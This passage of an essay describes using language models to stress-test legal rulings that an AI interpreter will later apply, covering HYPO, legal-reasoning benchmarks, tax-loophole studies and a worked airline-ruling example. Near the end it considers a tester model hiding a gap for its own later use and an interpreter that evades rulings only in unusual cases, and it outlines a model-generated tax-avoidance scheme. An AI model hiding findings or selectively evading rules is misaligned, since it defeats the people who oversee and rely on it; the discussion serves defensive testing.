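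Software companies routinely attack their own programs before release, but lawmakers rarely test draft laws this way. According to *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), only a handful of studies have looked for loopholes in tax law before taxpayers use them. One of these studies treats tax compliance as a software-testing problem and uses a language model to look for inconsistencies in the law.

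### Changing the facts on purpose

The idea of generating test cases by machine is much older than language models. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley developed a program called HYPO at the University of Massachusetts, where Edwina Rissland supervised his dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument*. HYPO dealt with disputes over software trade secrets. It stored about a dozen leading cases and about 30 "dimensions", each a kind of fact that could strengthen or weaken one side. For example, a company's claim weakens as it tells more outsiders its secret.

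*Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) describes five ways HYPO turned one case into another. It could make the case stronger or weaker along a dimension, push a fact to its extreme, add a missing fact so that a new dimension applied, change a related dimension, or move the case towards a decided one.

In one example, Widget-King sues a competitor that gained access to its confidential information, which Widget-King had also disclosed to five outsiders. HYPO raises the number of outsiders to 150, because in a real case a company lost after telling 100. Another company had told 6,000 people and won, since all of them had signed nondisclosure agreements, so HYPO adds agreements and then raises the number to ten million. The program did not account for the fact that a secret shared with ten million people is no longer a secret, but a lawyer who saw the case would.

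An earlier version of HYPO led a lawyer to a good distinction by accident. It changed a strong claim about computer hardware into one about bank accounting practices, a kind of business information that a precedent seemed to leave unprotected. The lawyer saw immediately that she could distinguish the precedent, because this information was also unique and gave its owner a large advantage. Rissland and Ashley then gave HYPO methods for producing such cases deliberately. Drafters should also test fact changes that don't look promising, because they will already have thought of most of the promising ones.

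### Keep, amend or abandon

US Supreme Court justices test arguments in much the same way. Rissland and Ashley cite the case of a school principal who searched a girl's handbag for cigarettes. When the state's lawyer said that the constitutional limits on searches did not apply to school administrators, a justice asked whether administrators could then strip-search a pupil.

*A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals* (Ashley, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) describes how a judge can challenge a lawyer's proposed test for deciding a case. The judge invents a case in which the test seems to give the wrong result, because it is too broad or too narrow. The lawyer can then defend that result, amend the test, or replace it. Bench-Capon (2023) associates this use of hypotheticals with oral argument, which comes before the decision, when the test is still easy to change.

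The main example is *California v. Carney*, in which police searched a motor home in a San Diego car park without a warrant. The state's lawyer argued that police need no warrant to search a self-propelled vehicle with wheels. A justice asked about a motor home that had stood in a mobile home park for three months, connected to water and electricity. The lawyer did not change his test, arguing that police can't know how long a vehicle has been there.

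Carney's lawyer proposed that police need a warrant to search anything that looks like a home. A justice asked about a Cadillac with curtains and a bed, so the lawyer limited his test to vehicles with objectively observable signs of a home. Asked about a van driving down the road, he added an exception for vehicles that could move imminently. But a working motor home can usually drive away within minutes, so he arguably conceded his client's case by adding that exception.

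A drafter can use all three responses. If she keeps the ruling, she can record the hypothetical as a resolved variant. If she amends it, she has better wording. If she has to abandon the test, she has learned that the stated reason was wrong. Founders have no client to defend and more time than the half hour Carney's lawyer had, so they should be more willing to start again.

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) uses language models to simulate questions from individual Supreme Court justices, including the hypotheticals a justice might use to test how far a position reaches.

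### Listing differences and judging them

A good tester must find differences between cases and recognise which matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) measured these abilities separately, again using trade-secret law.

They count the differences that the two escapes rely on, such as a missing leash or a new infection, as distinctions. To decide which distinctions are significant, they use a hierarchy in which facts support broader concerns, such as whether a company tried to keep its information secret, and those concerns support legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret. Each link is strong or weak, and an opposing fact with a strong link can block support that runs through a weak one.

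A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports a concern that nothing in the other case supports for the same side. She can downplay it if something else in the other case supports that concern for the same side. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it. Suppose the leash matters because it keeps the dog under control. A dog trained to stay beside the wheelchair is also under control, so the passenger can downplay the missing leash.

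The hierarchy supplies some of the intermediate reasoning that Mullins's model leaves out, but it doesn't test whether a difference matters under the reason a particular court gave, which is what a drafter most needs to know.

The researchers generated 253 test instances for each of three tasks. Each instance paired a new case with a precedent, and each case had four factors. A conventional program worked out the correct answers from the formal rules. In the first task, the models had to list every distinction. In the second, they had to assess whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, and in the third, they had to find all the significant distinctions.

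| Model | Lists every distinction | Assesses one distinction | Finds all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

The last column understates how well the models did, because a model scored nothing if it missed one significant distinction or included a wrong one. But strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores. Two cases with four factors each can differ in at most eight ways. If GPT-5 had judged eight distinctions independently at its 92% accuracy, it would have got all eight right about 52% of the time. It scored 23%, so either the cases in the last task were harder or the model made more mistakes when it had to do everything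 at once.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models produce longer reasoning when they are wrong. On the middle task, GPT-5 used 45% more reasoning tokens (the units of text a model processes) for wrong answers than for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly fewer. Hard cases probably cause both long reasoning and mistakes, but either way, a reviewer shouldn't trust a distinction more because the model's reasoning was long.

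The study covers one field of law, presents facts as labelled lists instead of prose, and tests six models, all from 2025. Current models may do much better. On this evidence, founders should use models to produce distinctions and have people judge them.

### Finding loopholes in tax law and legislation

Models that write distinctions also need to notice what a rule's wording allows. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) shows that they can do this at least sometimes. Studies of tax law and legislation give a better idea of how often.

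Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 known schemes for reducing US taxes. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme. According to a tax-law expert, o1-preview's scheme fully worked in 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 7.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. The taxpayer is the largest participant in a fund that makes two opposite bets. The fund closes the losing bet and passes most of the loss to her. The other participants then put in more money, so when the fund closes the winning bet later that year, most of the gain goes to them. The taxpayer ends up with a large tax loss and little of the matching profit.

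A tester that fails to find a workable distinction two times out of three is still useful, because the drafters can ignore its failures and fix the gaps it does find. An AI interpreter would also need only one workable distinction to avoid applying the ruling.

But somebody has to recognise the failures. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that it could no longer work, then asked models whether the scheme was "viable" even if not necessarily correct. Three newer reasoning models accepted between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken schemes. The same models accepted none when asked whether the schemes were *correct*. That contrast is partly built in, because the researchers had revised the broken steps until they got that result, but it is still a good reason not to ask an AI interpreter whether a distinction is "arguable".

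The models were also poor judges of the new schemes. Their grades had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's (1 would mean identical rankings). When a model graded single steps against a known answer, the correlation was 0.89. So a model can probably tell whether a distinction repeats one already on the list, but it is much less reliable at judging a new one.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, came closer to testing a draft before adoption. Lawyers planted serious flaws in real legislation. In one puzzle, they slightly changed definitions so that the law's duties no longer covered conduct it was plainly meant to prohibit. The researchers told six models to review the changed law for Australia's parliamentary drafters before it took effect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10% of the time, and the worst, o4-mini, 1.85%.

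The top score has a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best. Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, so a model got no credit for finding a different flaw. A one-paragraph ruling should be easier to search for flaws than a statute, but founders still should not be reassured if a single model finds nothing wrong with their draft.

### A testing procedure

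These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Give the draft and its variants to models from several developers. Ask for cases in which an interpreter could avoid the ruling, and separately for cases in which following it would be wrong.
2. Vary the instructions. One model can change each fact in turn, as HYPO did. Another can use a checklist such as the one by Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, which asks whether the shared feature is relevant, whether the two provisions have the same goal, whether another precedent is closer, and whether the old case is out of date.
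3. Merge duplicates. A thorn, a limp and a sore ear are all harmless ailments. Keep the different wordings, because one of them may fool the interpreter when the others don't.
4. Have at least two people decide independently whether each difference matters under the stated reason. They should not know which model proposed it.
5. Repair the text or add a variant. If the judges can't agree, the stated reason probably needs work.
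6. Test the new draft on cases the drafters haven't seen, and repeat all the earlier tests.
7. Stop according to a rule fixed in advance.

People have to judge the differences before anyone revises the draft. Otherwise the drafters may choose whatever wording produces the fewest arguments, which is how some of the rules in the study by He and colleagues became weaker.

### Two rounds on the airline ruling

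The two rounds below are an invented illustration, and no model produced these distinctions. The founders begin with their summary of the airline ruling and its six variants:

"Unless carrying the animal would endanger people on board, a passenger carrier that refuses a disabled passenger's assistance animal discriminates against her, because she cannot travel without it."

The models propose dozens of ailments, which the sore-paw variant already deals with. Four other proposals survive.

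| Round 1 proposal | Does it matter? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier offers to put the dog in the hold | No, she needs its help during the journey | Add "beside her" |
| The carrier offers a member of staff to guide her instead | Yes under the draft's words, but the founders think it shouldn't | Change the stated reason |
| A passenger in the next seat has a dangerous allergy to dogs | Not if the carrier can move him far enough away | Narrow the exception |
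| On an evacuation flight, the dog would take a person's place | Yes, but the draft considers only people on board | Add a variant that the carrier wins |

The staff guide is the most useful proposal because it shows that the founders chose the wrong reason. They wrote that the passenger cannot travel without her dog, so a carrier can answer that with a guide, she can. But they never meant to let an airline replace the dog with a stranger at the gate. They wanted to protect her reliance on the dog, so they write a second draft:

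"A passenger carrier discriminates against a disabled passenger if it refuses to let her travel with her assistance animal beside her, because she relies on the animal's help to travel. The refusal is not discrimination if carrying the animal would endanger people on board despite every precaution the carrier could take."

The models attack this draft too.

| Round 2 proposal | Does it matter? | Repair |
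|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user needs her pet only because she is afraid of flying | Yes, her disability is not the reason she needs it | Connect her reliance to her disability |
| The carrier could fly the infected dog safely by cancelling every other booking | No, the founders don't want to require that | Replace "every precaution" |
| The carrier accepts the dog but charges for a second seat, which she can't afford | The founders disagree | Leave open, and say so |

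Both problems that the founders repair in this round came from the previous round's repairs. The third draft reads:

"A passenger carrier that refuses to let a disabled passenger travel with her assistance animal beside her discriminates against her, because her disability makes her rely on the animal's help to travel. The refusal is not discrimination if carrying the animal would endanger people on board even after ordinary precautions, such as moving passengers to other seats."

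The summary has grown from 27 words to 50 and now contains the word "ordinary", which an interpreter could stretch. The founders also have to recheck their variants. The pet variant states the airline wins because refusing the dog does not stop the passenger from travelling. Under the new reason, that sentence would help a carrier that offers a staff guide, so the founders must rewrite it. They should also state in the infected-dog variant that moving passengers to other seats would not remove the danger.

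### When to stop

A model can always write another distinction, so founders can't keep testing until it runs out. They could stop, for example, after three rounds in a row produce no distinction that people accept as a real gap in the ruling.

Drafters can also estimate how many gaps remain by comparing the results of two models that tested the draft separately. Suppose the first model finds 30 real gaps and the second finds 20, with 15 in common. The first has found 15 of the second's 20, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the gaps, its 30 are 75% of the total, so the total is 40. Together the models have found 35, so about five remain. If both models tend to miss the same gaps, this estimate is too low.

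Testing how the interpreter itself decides cases gives different information. Suppose the founders have it decide 300 new cases and it draws no evasive distinctions. An interpreter that drew them in 1% of cases would pass this test only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The founders can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate on similar cases is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 1,000 evasive decisions in 100,000.

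Passing the test is much better evidence against careless mistakes than against deliberate evasion, because the result applies only to similar cases. If the interpreter only misreads rulings now and then, its mistakes in the test should resemble its later ones. But an interpreter that deliberately evades a ruling can follow it 300 times and depart from it only in an unusual case that offers a good excuse.

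### Gaps that testers miss or hide

Using several models helps less if they all make the same mistakes. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases governed by older or newer versions of a statute. All nine scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Newer models in the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families were also worse on the old law. An interpreter of reference rulings will eventually apply very old text. If all the models used for testing share a bias toward newer law, the tests may not reveal the same bias in the interpreter.

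Founders can reduce this problem by including tests that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as HYPO's mechanical changes to each fact. They can also ask people who know the subject from experience, such as a guide-dog trainer, who might immediately think of a distinction that five models missed.

A tester could also find a gap and not report it. This is a particular danger if the same model will later be the interpreter, because it may save its best distinction for its own use. The founders could plant known gaps in a draft, as Sadler and Sherburn did, and see how many the tester reports. That would catch a tester that makes little effort, but a careful one could report every planted gap and hide only the one it would use later.

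Reading the model's internal signals might also help. Zhang and Ashley found that even a single internal feature could detect a legal factor. At the best of the three layers they tested in each model, detection scores were above 0.86 for every factor, where 0.5 is chance. If a tester's internal signals indicated that a dog had no ticket, but the tester's report never mentioned tickets, reviewers could investigate.

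Some test results should stay secret. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 tax schemes, partly to keep the rest out of future models' training data and partly to stop people from using them. Founders should publish the distinctions they have rejected, because the interpreter needs them, but they should keep the unseen test cases and any unrepaired gaps secret.

The hardest problem is that the text stays the same while models improve. A draft that holds up against every model today might fail against one built in thirty years. If the interpreter will always be the same model, founders can test the draft on that model. If later models will replace it, the founding text should require people to repeat the tests before each replacement, and whoever may amend the text should repair any new gaps before the new model takes over.

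Changes elsewhere in the law can also open a gap in a ruling. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but the deputy prime minister lost his seat in 2017 after Australians discovered how this rule interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. The airline ruling could have a similar problem if a later law changed which animals count as "assistance animals". Testing the ruling alone would miss this, so testers should also give the models the surrounding law and repeat the tests when that law changes.
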